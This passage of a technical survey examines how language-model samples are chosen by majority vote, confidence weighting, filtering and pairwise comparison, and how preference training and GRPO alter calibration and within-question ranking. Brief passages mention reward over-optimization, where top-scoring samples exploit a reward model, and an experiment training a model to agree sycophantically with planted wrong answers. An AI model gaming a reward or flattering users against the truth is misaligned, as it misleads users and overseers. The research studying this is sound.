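Recent work finds that many models also share errors in specialist subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. Shared errors could explain why the vote scored below the best model, but so could giving weak and strong models equal votes.

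Agreement on a wrong option also has to be compared with chance. With three wrong options, two models that guess at random will agree a third of the time when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this baseline and still finds substantial agreement. Models agree more when they share a developer or architecture, or are similar in size. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement partly depends on how strongly a question's wrong options attract models in general, so it compares each pair of models with what the others do on the same question.

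The wording of a question can lead a model to the same wrong answer in most samples. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, give an example from a model that answers questions about images. The prompt includes the statement "A seed grows into a tree", but the correct answer, according to the picture, is "leaf". The model answered "seed" in five of eight samples and "leaf" in three, so the vote returned the answer that the text suggested.

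Zheng and Kurban tried to correct such errors by asking again with cropped or slightly altered images. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, this raised accuracy from 54.4% to 86.2%. But adding the same number of short answers about the original image, without written reasoning, raised it to 87.6%. Changing how the generator answered shifted the most common answer, and altering the image contributed nothing. On ViLP, the benchmark built around misleading statements like the one about the seed, neither method changed accuracy by more than a point.

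If a wrong answer wins because it is the generator's most probable one, it should win again in a fresh set of samples. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested this on planning tasks, in which the answer is a sequence of tool calls. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in 24 of 25 cases where the vote had rejected an available correct plan. It also won in 14 of 15 cases when the plans were generated a different way. Changing the procedure made more difference with GPT-4o-mini, where the same wrong plan won in only 5 of 22 cases and the average vote share of the winning wrong plan fell from 68% to 41%. Voting still failed on 22 tasks under the new procedure, so more varied answers didn't make the correct one win.

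This is a reason to be cautious about Bay and Yearick's proposal to spread the answers out with a higher temperature, varied prompts or a mixture of models. Spreading them out also lowers the probability of the correct answer, unless the change affects the wrong answer more. They have described a test of the idea but haven't run it.

As models improve, they make fewer errors, but the errors that remain seem to be more widely shared. *Correlated Errors* finds that more accurate models agree more in their mistakes, especially when both models in a pair are accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies models acting as judges, cites a similar result from earlier work by Goel and colleagues. This is possibly because better models no longer make careless errors, so their remaining errors are on the questions whose wrong answers seem most plausible.

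Faulty grading can make shared errors look more common than they are. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the six of 198 GPQA questions on which four models from different families were unanimously marked wrong. On two of them, the models' answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The paper counts the other four as real shared errors, but on one of these the models gave 1,900 kJ/mol where the answer key had 11.44 kJ/g, which the paper describes as the same quantity per gram. That looks more like a mismatch of units than a misconception. On 530 math problems, the four models were never unanimously wrong.

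Forecasting errors are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Some of this correlation may come from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Giving confident samples more votes

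A natural way to improve on the vote is to let confident samples count for more. If $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$, each answer's total is

$$T(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}w_i,$$

and the answer with the highest total wins. If the rule for setting weights stays the same as $N$ grows, $T(a)/N$ approaches $p(a)\,\bar w(a)$, where $\bar w(a)$ is the average weight of the samples that give answer $a$. So weighted voting has a ceiling too. It settles on the answer with the largest product of frequency and average weight, and more samples can't change that.

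The simplest way to weight votes by confidence is to add up the confidence scores for each answer. Kang and colleagues note that the result depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose three samples give one answer with scores of 10 each, and two samples give another with scores of 14 each. The first answer wins by 30 to 28. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves their order unchanged, but the second answer now wins by 18 to 15. Adding up average log-probabilities would be even worse, because they are negative and each extra vote would lower an answer's total.

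Averaging the scores for each answer avoids the problem of scale but ignores how many samples gave the answer. Kang and colleagues compared these rules, using self-certainty, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to the MATH test set:

| Rule | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident single sample | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Highest average for an answer | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Plain vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
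| Highest sum for an answer | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Rank-weighted vote, p = 0.5 | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Rank-weighted vote, p = 1.2 | 58.9% | **64.1%** |

Averaging lost 14 points as the number of samples grew, while choosing the single most confident sample gained two. Kang and colleagues say only that averaging may not give enough credit to frequent answers. Rare answers probably win because one confident sample is enough to give them a high average.

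The equal-spread bell curves from earlier show how this could happen if every wrong sample gives a different answer. In that example, half the samples are correct and their scores average 0.5, while the wrong samples' scores average 0. With 64 samples, the correct answer's average covers 32 scores, so it is very close to 0.5. Each wrong answer's average is a single score, and the highest of those 32 is usually around 2, so the correct answer almost never wins. With 8 samples, it wins about 27% of the time.

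Choosing the single most confident sample works far better here. It is right about three times in four at N = 64, because the correct answer also has 32 chances to produce a high score, which averaging takes away. In practice, wrong answers often repeat, which probably explains why accuracy fell less on MATH than in this example.

The rank-weighted rule is a version of the Borda count, a voting method that gives points for rank. Kang and colleagues sort the samples by confidence and give the sample at rank $r$ a weight of

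$$(N-r+1)^p.$$

With $p=0$ every sample has one vote, and as $p$ grows the rule approaches confidence selection. Take five samples, where the two most confident have the answer "12" and the other three have "15". With $p=0$, "15" wins by 3 to 2. With $p=1$ the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so "12" wins by 9 to 6. Ranks don't depend on the scale of the scores, so a sample with an extremely high score gets no more than the first-place weight.

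The improvement over plain voting on MATH was small, 0.7 points at N = 64. Kang and colleagues also tried several values of $p$ on the same problems, so the best one may look slightly better than it would on new problems. Too much weight on confidence lowered accuracy, which fell to 60.0% at N = 64 with $p=2$, below the plain vote.

*Majority of the Bests* uses a similar rule. It repeatedly draws a random subset of the samples, finds the top scorer in each, and returns the answer that wins most often. If each subset has $m$ samples, a sample's chance of having the top score in a subset is roughly proportional to $(N-r+1)^{m-1}$, so the rule is close to a Borda vote with $p=m-1$. The paper uses scores from reward models and reports better results than ordinary best-of-N in 25 of 30 setups.

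### Discarding unconfident samples before the vote

Filtering is a stricter form of weighting that gives discarded samples a weight of zero. DeepConf keeps a fixed share of the samples, such as the most confident half. This discards useful votes when nearly all the samples are good, and it may keep mostly bad samples when the question is hard.

*Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DistriVoting, a method that sets the confidence cutoff separately for each question. It assumes that the confidence scores are a mixture of two bell curves, one for correct samples and one for wrong ones, and fits both without knowing which samples are correct. It then keeps the samples assigned to the curve with the higher average.

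DistriVoting then uses the discarded samples to find an answer that is probably wrong. It takes a vote among them, giving the least confident samples the most weight, and removes the winning answer from the kept group unless that answer also wins in the kept group. It then divides the remaining samples into bands by confidence. A weighted vote picks a winner in each band, and a second weighted vote chooses among the winners.

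Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per question on four math contests and GPQA Diamond. Their average accuracies were:

| Rule | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| Best-of-N | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Weighted vote among the top half, as in DeepConf | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Weighted vote among the higher bell curve | 76.6% | 75.8% |
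| Full DistriVoting | **77.0%** | **76.0%** |

Weighting alone added about 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from the filter, and the later steps added little. The largest improvement was on HMMT, where DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 69.1% with a plain vote to 82.6% with full DistriVoting, or about four more correct answers out of 30. Qwen3-32B gained less than one correct answer. Yang and colleagues calculated their error ranges by repeating the procedure on the same questions, so the ranges don't show how well the gains would carry over to other contests.

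The filter depends on correct samples being the more confident group. If wrong samples are more confident, as Kong and colleagues found on hard programming problems, the filter discards the correct ones first. It also fits two curves to every question, even when all the samples are wrong.

### Comparing answers in pairs

*Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an idea in voting theory, that the option with the most first-choice votes can lose to another option when voters compare just those two. A language model's samples don't rank the alternatives, so Hua and colleagues use confidence in place of rankings.

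For two answers $u$ and $v$, they compare every sample that gives $u$ with every sample that gives $v$. The result, $Y_{uv}$, is the share of pairs in which $u$'s sample is more confident minus the share in which $v$'s is. They then average $Y_{uv}$ over all of $u$'s rivals, giving rivals with more votes more influence. This average, $s_u$, lies between −1 and 1, and the final score is

$$\text{votes}(u)\times e^{s_u}.$$

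With two answers, the adjustment can change the ratio of their scores by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. One sample can therefore outweigh seven if it is more confident than all of them (1 × 2.72 against 7 × 0.37, or 2.58), but not eight. This limits the problem that made averaging fail, though it can still occur when there are few samples.

On contest problems, the method was noticeably more accurate than the vote. With 32 samples from Qwen3-8B and DeepConf's score, it raised accuracy from 81.5% to 86.7% on AIME 2024 and from 55.9% to 58.7% on HMMT. Choosing the most confident sample gave 79.3% and 53.7%. Across 33 combinations of model and benchmark, the method beat voting methods by about 2 points on average.

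For code, where samples rarely match, the pairwise rule often picks the same program as choosing by confidence, because the program with the highest confidence wins every comparison. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 52.4% both with the pairwise rule and with the sample that had the highest self-certainty.

### When confidence can overturn a wrong majority

For weighted voting, the condition follows from the limit given earlier. A correct minority wins with many samples if

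$$\frac{\bar w_{\text{correct}}}{\bar w_{\text{wrong}}}>\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{correct}}}.$$

In the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, correct samples need at least 25% more weight on average. A filter that keeps 56% of the correct samples and 44% of the wrong ones meets this condition.

We can state the same condition using Mallappa's measure of within-question ranking, on which 0.5 is chance. Suppose there are only two answers, with $k$ wrong votes per correct vote. A Borda vote with $p=1$ then needs a score above $\tfrac12+(k^2-1)/4k$ on this measure, and the pairwise rule needs one above $\tfrac12+(\log k)/4$.

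| Wrong votes per correct vote | Ranking needed, Borda (p = 1) | Ranking needed, pairwise rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Impossible | 0.77 |
| 5 | Impossible | 0.90 |

DeepConf scored about 0.6 on this measure, and confidence of that quality could overturn only narrow majorities. That score is for all questions in a benchmark, and the ranking may well be worse on questions where the vote is wrong.

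Confidence strengthens a wrong majority whenever the ranking is below 0.5. If the ranking is far enough below 0.5, confidence can also overturn a correct majority. When the correct answer leads by 5 votes to 4, the pairwise rule rejects it if the ranking is below 0.44, and the Borda vote rejects it if the ranking is below 0.39. The pairwise rule corrects more wrong majorities than the Borda vote, but it also overturns more correct ones.

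Hua and colleagues present evidence that confidence often favors a correct minority answer. They looked at cases where the vote was wrong but the correct answer had appeared among the samples. In 70% to 92% of these, depending on the model and benchmark, samples with the correct answer tended to have higher confidence than those with some wrong answer that had at least as many votes. As the main text describes this test, that wrong answer need not be the one that won the vote, so a correct answer might pass even if the winner had higher confidence. A correct answer with only one or two samples could also pass by luck. The method's average gain of 2 points is a better guide to what it can do.

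Bahuguna found no such advantage on GPQA Diamond. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answer, he measured how much more probable the chosen option letter was than the next-best letter. Even for samples that disagreed with the majority, the typical ratio was over 700 million to one. The model has already reached a letter in its written reasoning by then, so nearly every sample looks certain. When he pooled all the questions, very large ratios were 5.9 percentage points more common among correct samples than among incorrect ones. When he compared samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval that included zero.

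Other kinds of evidence may correct a wrong vote more safely. Ma and Zhang generated eight more responses from the same model and replaced the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. This rarely changed the result. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses usually didn't agree on any answer.

They then had the model write eight programs to solve the problem and ran them. When at least six programs agreed on an answer different from the vote, that answer replaced it. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. The experiment covered only a few questions, and it can't separate the effect of running the code from the effect of asking for a program.

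## What preference training does to the confidence signal

The generator's training affects how well its confidence ranks samples. A *base model* has only been trained to predict text. Developers then usually tune it on example answers (instruction tuning) and on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

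Many researchers have found that tuned models are overconfident. Most of them measured calibration, though, and confidence selection needs good within-question ranking.

### Calibration and ranking are different properties

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $K$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps:

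$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{K}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which perfect calibration doesn't help in choosing an answer. A model makes two guesses at one question and three at another, and one guess at each question is right. It gives each guess at the first question a confidence of 1/2 and each guess at the second 1/3. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, and correctly indicates that the first question is safer to answer. But all the guesses at each question have the same confidence, so choosing by confidence is the same as choosing at random.

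Poorly calibrated confidence can also select well. If every correct sample scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, calibration is very poor on hard questions, but choosing the most confident sample gives a correct answer whenever at least one sample is correct.

A low ECE can come from a score that contains no information about individual answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that giving every answer the model's overall accuracy as its confidence pushes the error toward zero. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) report a case of this in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. When they trained a model only to reduce its calibration error on four-option questions, the error fell almost to zero and accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

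Many repairs for poor calibration rescale the finished scores. If the same strictly increasing function $g$ applies to every sample, then $s_i>s_j$ always means $g(s_i)>g(s_j)$, so the same sample wins at every N. Rescaling can therefore improve calibration, but never the choice made by confidence selection. (It can change a confidence-weighted vote, which adds the scores up.)

Changing the token temperature, by contrast, alters the probabilities before they go into the score. Suppose outputs A and B have two tokens each, and only two tokens are possible at each position. The drawn tokens have probabilities 0.95 and 0.4 in A, and 0.6 and 0.6 in B. The table gives the total probability of each output when the same text is scored at different temperatures.

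| Temperature used for scoring | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | **0.48** |
| 1 | **0.38** | 0.36 |
| 2 | **0.37** | 0.30 |

A lower temperature raises probabilities above one half and reduces those below it, so A's one unlikely token lowers its score more. The outputs have the same length, so choosing by average log-probability gives the same winners.

On a multiple-choice question, only the probability of one answer letter matters, and temperature can't change which letter is most probable. Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature to a DPO-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. This lowered its ECE from 0.195 to 0.113 and left its accuracy unchanged.

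Matrix scaling recalculates each option's score from the scores of all the options, so it can change their order. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) found that it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points for three versions of Qwen3-8B. But fitting it took 200 questions with known answers, and it needs a fixed set of options, which free-form samples don't have.

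### How much post-training harms calibration

OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the best known early evidence, compared the model before and after RLHF and found that calibration got worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine more recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none included calibration results. The newer measurements therefore come from models whose weights are public.

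*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The paper tests each tuned model with the same plain prompt as the base model, and again in the tuned model's usual chat format. The table gives the calibration errors.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
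|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the error by 0.131 on average and the chat format by another 0.027, while accuracy improved by 3.7 and 1.1 points. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time in the chat format. A model that was completely certain of every answer and right that often would have an error of 0.42, so Gemma's confidence in its chosen answer had almost no connection with its accuracy. (The paper describes the error as covering all four options, but Gemma's figures fit a calculation on the chosen option alone.)

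This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the tuned versions went through every stage of post-training. Xiao and colleagues tested four models tuned with DPO or RLHF and found errors between 0.142 and 0.201. But they chose these models for their poor calibration, and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. So their figures don't represent preference-trained models in general.

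### Why tuned models become overconfident

Xiao and colleagues blame *preference collapse*, in which a model favors the preferred answer far more strongly than people do. The standard formula for RLHF shows how this can happen. Training tries to raise the reward $r$ without moving too far from the original model $\pi_0$, and a constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

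where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO aims at the same result.

Suppose that 70% of people prefer one answer to another. The usual reward model then gives the two answers a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{8.47}$, so a model that originally produced both equally often would produce the preferred one about 4,800 times as often as the other. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

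The formula also has a consequence for choosing among samples. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every sample of a question, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Choosing by total log-probability therefore means choosing by the original log-probability plus the reward, with one unit of reward counting as much as ten units of log-probability when $\beta=0.1$. If the reward favors correct answers, preference training should improve confidence selection. If it favors something else, the top-scoring sample may exploit the reward, as in the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured with separate reward models. Actual training stops short of the ideal, so how much of the reward ends up in the score has to be measured.

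Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often prefer confident responses whether or not they are correct. If confident wording earned an extra 0.3 of reward, the formula would multiply the probability of the response by about 20.

Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a deliberately bad reward: it rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for words that express certainty. After 750 training steps, the calibration error on MMLU had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The training was short, and before training the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so stronger training might have had a larger effect. But this experiment gives no clear evidence that rewarding confident language makes the token probabilities overconfident.

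Tuned models also give higher confidence to answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's previous message or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16, 18 or 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's message, depending on how they asked.

This bias may matter little for confidence selection. All the samples are the generator's own text, and if each gets the same boost, their order doesn't change. The boost would do harm only if it were larger for wrong answers, and the reported averages combine right and wrong options, so they don't show whether it is. Moving the answer to the user's message improves calibration, but its effect on ranking is unknown.

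### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Much recent post-training uses no preferences. For math and code, software can check whether an answer is right, and the result serves as the reward. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several samples per question, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average, and lowers the probability of the rest.

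In theory, training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one could produce an excellent confidence signal, because the formula for RLHF then adds $1/\beta$ to the log-probability of every correct sample and nothing to the wrong ones. But this holds only for questions in the training set, and the formula assumes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which many GRPO runs leave out.

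Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on math problems and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. The mean rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. (The paper defines confidence as the total probability of the output, but values this high for long solutions suggest that it divided by length.)

Ma and colleagues say that without a term to encourage variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct solution. This claim is too strong, because any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, although the reward does nothing to preserve that mixture.

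The effect on ranking is less consistent. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, before and after training with a correct-or-wrong reward. "Stated" confidence is a number the model writes when asked.

| Experiment | Confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five math sets | Token probabilities | 0.776 | 0.749 |
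| Ma and colleagues, five math sets | Stated | 0.609 | 0.532 |
| Wu and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Stated | 0.787 | 0.877 |
| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME | Stated | 0.715 | 0.786 |

The math averages for Ma and colleagues are calculated from their results for each set; their own summary gives 0.796 for the first average. After GRPO, AUROC rose on three code benchmarks. It went from 0.634 to 0.693 on one version of LiveCodeBench and from 0.659 to 0.788 on a later one. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method.

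Calibration error can also improve while the ranking gets worse. On the math sets, the calibration error for token probabilities fell after GRPO because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, closer to the model's confidence, but AUROC, which measures the ranking, got worse.

These AUROC figures may come from comparing answers to different questions. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, compared only answers to the same question, scoring them by perplexity. As they trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO, accuracy rose and within-question AUROC steadily fell. On AIME 2025, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 0.63 and the 7-billion-parameter one at 0.54, barely better than chance. This is the most direct evidence that training can raise accuracy while worsening the ranking that confidence selection depends on.

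Their explanation is that GRPO gives every correct sample in a group the same push, however confident the model already is in it. To a first approximation, this increases the difference between the average log-probabilities of correct and wrong samples, but that doesn't necessarily improve how the samples are ranked by confidence.

Suppose two correct samples have average log-probabilities of −0.10 and −0.50, and two wrong ones have −0.30 and −0.40. One correct sample scores above both wrong ones and the other scores below both, so AUROC is 0.5. Raising the top sample from −0.10 to −0.02 widens the gap between the correct and wrong means from 0.05 to 0.09, but the ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.5.

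This argument proves that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking, but not that it must make the ranking worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the model overfitting easy samples, which makes both correct and wrong solutions more probable. That doesn't fully explain the fall, because AUROC would stay the same if every sample kept its place in the ranking. Some wrong samples must also have gained more than some correct ones.

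### From overconfidence to worse choices at large N

Overconfidence could affect confidence selection in three ways. First, it could make the scores more alike. The drop in variance that Ma and colleagues reported corresponds to a fall in standard deviation from about 0.08 to 0.03. This does no harm if the answers' scores stay in the same order.

Selection by confidence would get worse if preference training pushed more wrong samples close to the maximum possible score. Average log-probability can't exceed zero, so more samples crowd just below that limit as confidence rises. In the invented example below, training raises single-sample accuracy but moves wrong samples toward the limit faster than it moves correct ones. Samples near the limit outscore all others, but among them the score doesn't distinguish correct from wrong.

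| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 50% | 55% |
| Share of correct samples near the limit | 10% | 60% |
| Share of wrong samples near the limit | 2% | 40% |
| Accuracy of confidence selection with many samples | 83% | 65% |

After preference training, a single answer from the model is better, but the answer selected from many is worse. Before training, 6% of samples are near the limit, and five in six of those are correct. Afterward, 51% are near it, and about two in three of those are correct. The trained model also reaches its final accuracy with far fewer samples, because it needs only 5 to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one near the limit, compared with 49 before training.

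Training can also leave fewer distinct answers to choose from. If all the samples for a question end in the same answer, selection can't change accuracy on that question at any N. So a model whose samples nearly always agree may show a flat accuracy curve instead of a rise and fall.

A more concentrated model also reaches its sequence mode with far fewer samples. If every token in a 200-token solution has a probability of 0.88, the average confidence Ma and colleagues reported before training, the whole solution appears about once in 130 billion samples. At 0.98 per token, it appears about once in 57, and a set of 64 samples has a 68% chance of containing it. Reaching the sequence mode sooner helps only if that sequence is correct.

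The claim that post-training makes confidence selection fail sooner is an inference from changes in calibration, ranking and spread. No experiment in this section compared confidence selection on a base model and on its post-trained version.

There is also evidence that tuned models keep a useful signal. The gains from confidence selection that Kang, Huang, Kong and their colleagues reported came from tuned models, so post-training does not always destroy the ranking. These results don't show whether a base model would have gained more or less from selection.

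### Whether training repairs improve selection

Several groups have changed the training to make confidence more reliable. The table compares four of these methods with ordinary post-training.

| Method | Confidence signal | Effect on the signal | Result when choosing among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Probability of the answer letter | ECE of 0.02–0.07, down from 0.14–0.20 | No test |
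| Ma and colleagues | Stated | ECE of 0.13, against 0.37 with GRPO | No test |
| Wang and colleagues | Average log-probability | Within-question AUROC of 0.79, against 0.54 with GRPO (7B model, AIME 2025) | 38.3% for a weighted vote, against 33.3% with GRPO |
| Wu and colleagues | Stated | AUROC of 0.90, against 0.79 with PPO (BeyondAIME) | Better than majority vote |

Xiao and colleagues further trained preference-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Accuracy on new questions from the same sets rose by 1 to 4 points, so the training must have changed the top option on some of them, which temperature scaling can't do. A second version, which also learned to predict the text of the questions, raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83% on those sets but only from 78% to 80% on a separate one. Both versions were used only for single-letter answers, and better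 probabilities for the letters A to D may not improve the score of a written solution, which has hundreds of tokens.

Ma and colleagues had the model write a confidence figure after its answer, and trained the reasoning and the figure with separate rewards. The target for the figure combined whether that answer was right with the share of the group's answers that were right. That share is the same for every sample of a question, so training on it can't teach the model which sample to choose.

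One variant used only the group's share as its target. It had the highest AUROC of any method on MATH-500, 0.874, although its confidence reward did not encourage it to rank a correct sample above a wrong one for the same question. This is a strong reason not to treat a high AUROC as evidence that a method ranks samples well within a question, unless the AUROC compares only samples from the same question.

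The reward used by Wu and colleagues encourages a model to give its correct answers to a question higher confidence than its wrong ones. If the model states a confidence $p$, it earns $2p-p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is $2pq-p^2$, which is highest at $p=q$. If half the samples for a question are correct, stating 0.5 for all of them earns 0.25 on average, while stating 1 for the correct ones and 0 for the wrong ones earns 0.5.

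They also tested selection on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, by returning the answer with the highest stated confidence and by weighting votes by stated confidence. They report that the trained confidence did better than majority voting and the confidence stated by a model with ordinary PPO training. Their written summary gives no accuracies and doesn't separate the results of the two selection methods. The result is encouraging for confidence that a model has learned to state, but it isn't evidence that token probabilities have become better for selection.

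Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, also reward the solution and the stated confidence separately. They compare each confidence figure with those for other samples that were equally right or wrong, so the model isn't penalized twice for a bad solution. They report that the method preserves the gains from confidence-weighted voting. This is a weaker claim than improving those gains, and it again concerns voting.

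The method of Wang and colleagues is the only one in the table designed to repair the score used in confidence selection. It replaces GRPO's equal updates with updates whose size depends on how the samples rank by that score. A correct sample gets a large update if wrong samples outscore it, and a small one if it already scores well above them. Within-question AUROC improved substantially, and accuracy stayed about as high as with GRPO.

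The selection test is less convincing. It used 16 samples per question and added up $e^{\ell}$ for each final answer, where $\ell$ is a sample's average log-probability. If these weights lie between 0.9 and 1, the result is almost a plain majority vote, and an answer with 8 votes can't beat one with 9. The 5-point gain could come from more samples reaching the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues don't report a plain vote for comparison. The gain is also only about three of the 60 AIME problems.

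To keep training stable, the method also ignores wrong solutions whose perplexity under the original model is below 1.05 (an average token probability above about 95%), on the theory that they are nearly correct. This could matter at large N, because these are the wrong solutions most likely to be chosen by confidence, and the training does nothing to lower their scores. AUROC could still rise a lot if the method fixed the order of the other samples.

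Directly limiting confidence during training has worked less well. Xiao and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced calibration errors only to between 0.10 and 0.19. It could also make total log-probability favor short answers more strongly, for the reason Stahlberg gives.

Wang and colleagues tested SimKO, which they describe as a form of label smoothing for reinforcement learning. Models trained with it ranked answers well enough to be very precise when they answered only the questions they were most confident about. But SimKO also lowered accuracy, and the better ranking didn't make up for having fewer correct samples to choose from. Its weighted vote was the worst of the six methods compared, at 11.7% for the smaller model and 23.3% for the larger one, against 20.3% and 33.3% with GRPO.

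## Does accuracy rise and then fall as samples are added?

Adding samples can't lower the highest confidence score among them, so the selected answer's score rises or stays level as N grows. A Goodhart curve also requires accuracy to rise above single-sample accuracy, peak, and then fall by more than the noise, all on the same questions.

### Telling a Goodhart curve from other shapes

The table gives invented accuracies for a Goodhart curve and for two shapes that are easy to mistake for it.

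| Samples (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart curve | 50% | 58% | 61% | 54% | 45% |
| Plateau | 50% | 58% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Worse than a random sample throughout | 50% | 47% | 44% | 42% | 41% |

With the Goodhart curve, accuracy is higher at 16 samples than at one, but by 256 it has fallen below where it started. With the plateau, samples beyond 16 only waste computation. In the last row, taking more than one sample never helps, because the score favors wrong answers from the start. Measuring only N = 1 and N = 256 would show a loss in both the first and last rows, but would miss the first row's 11-point gain at N = 16.

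Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to Goodhart's law. In universal self-consistency, the generator reads all of its own samples and selects the most consistent one. Kang and colleagues found that its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 87.3% to 85.7% on GSM8K as the number of samples rose from 8 to 64. This method doesn't maximize a score, so the more likely cause is that 64 solutions make a very long prompt for a small model.

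Noise can make accuracy appear to rise and then fall. Even a flat curve has a highest point if it is noisy, so choosing the peak after seeing the data exaggerates the fall. A safer method finds the peak on half the questions and measures the fall on the other half, though even this is hard with a small benchmark. Suppose that on a contest with 30 problems, going from 16 to 128 samples turns five right answers wrong and one wrong answer right. Accuracy has fallen by 13 points, but if each of the six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time.

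A slow rise can also pass for a plateau. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, consider a score and a true quality that are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. They prove that the top-scoring sample has an expected quality of

$$\rho\,\mathbb E\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big],$$

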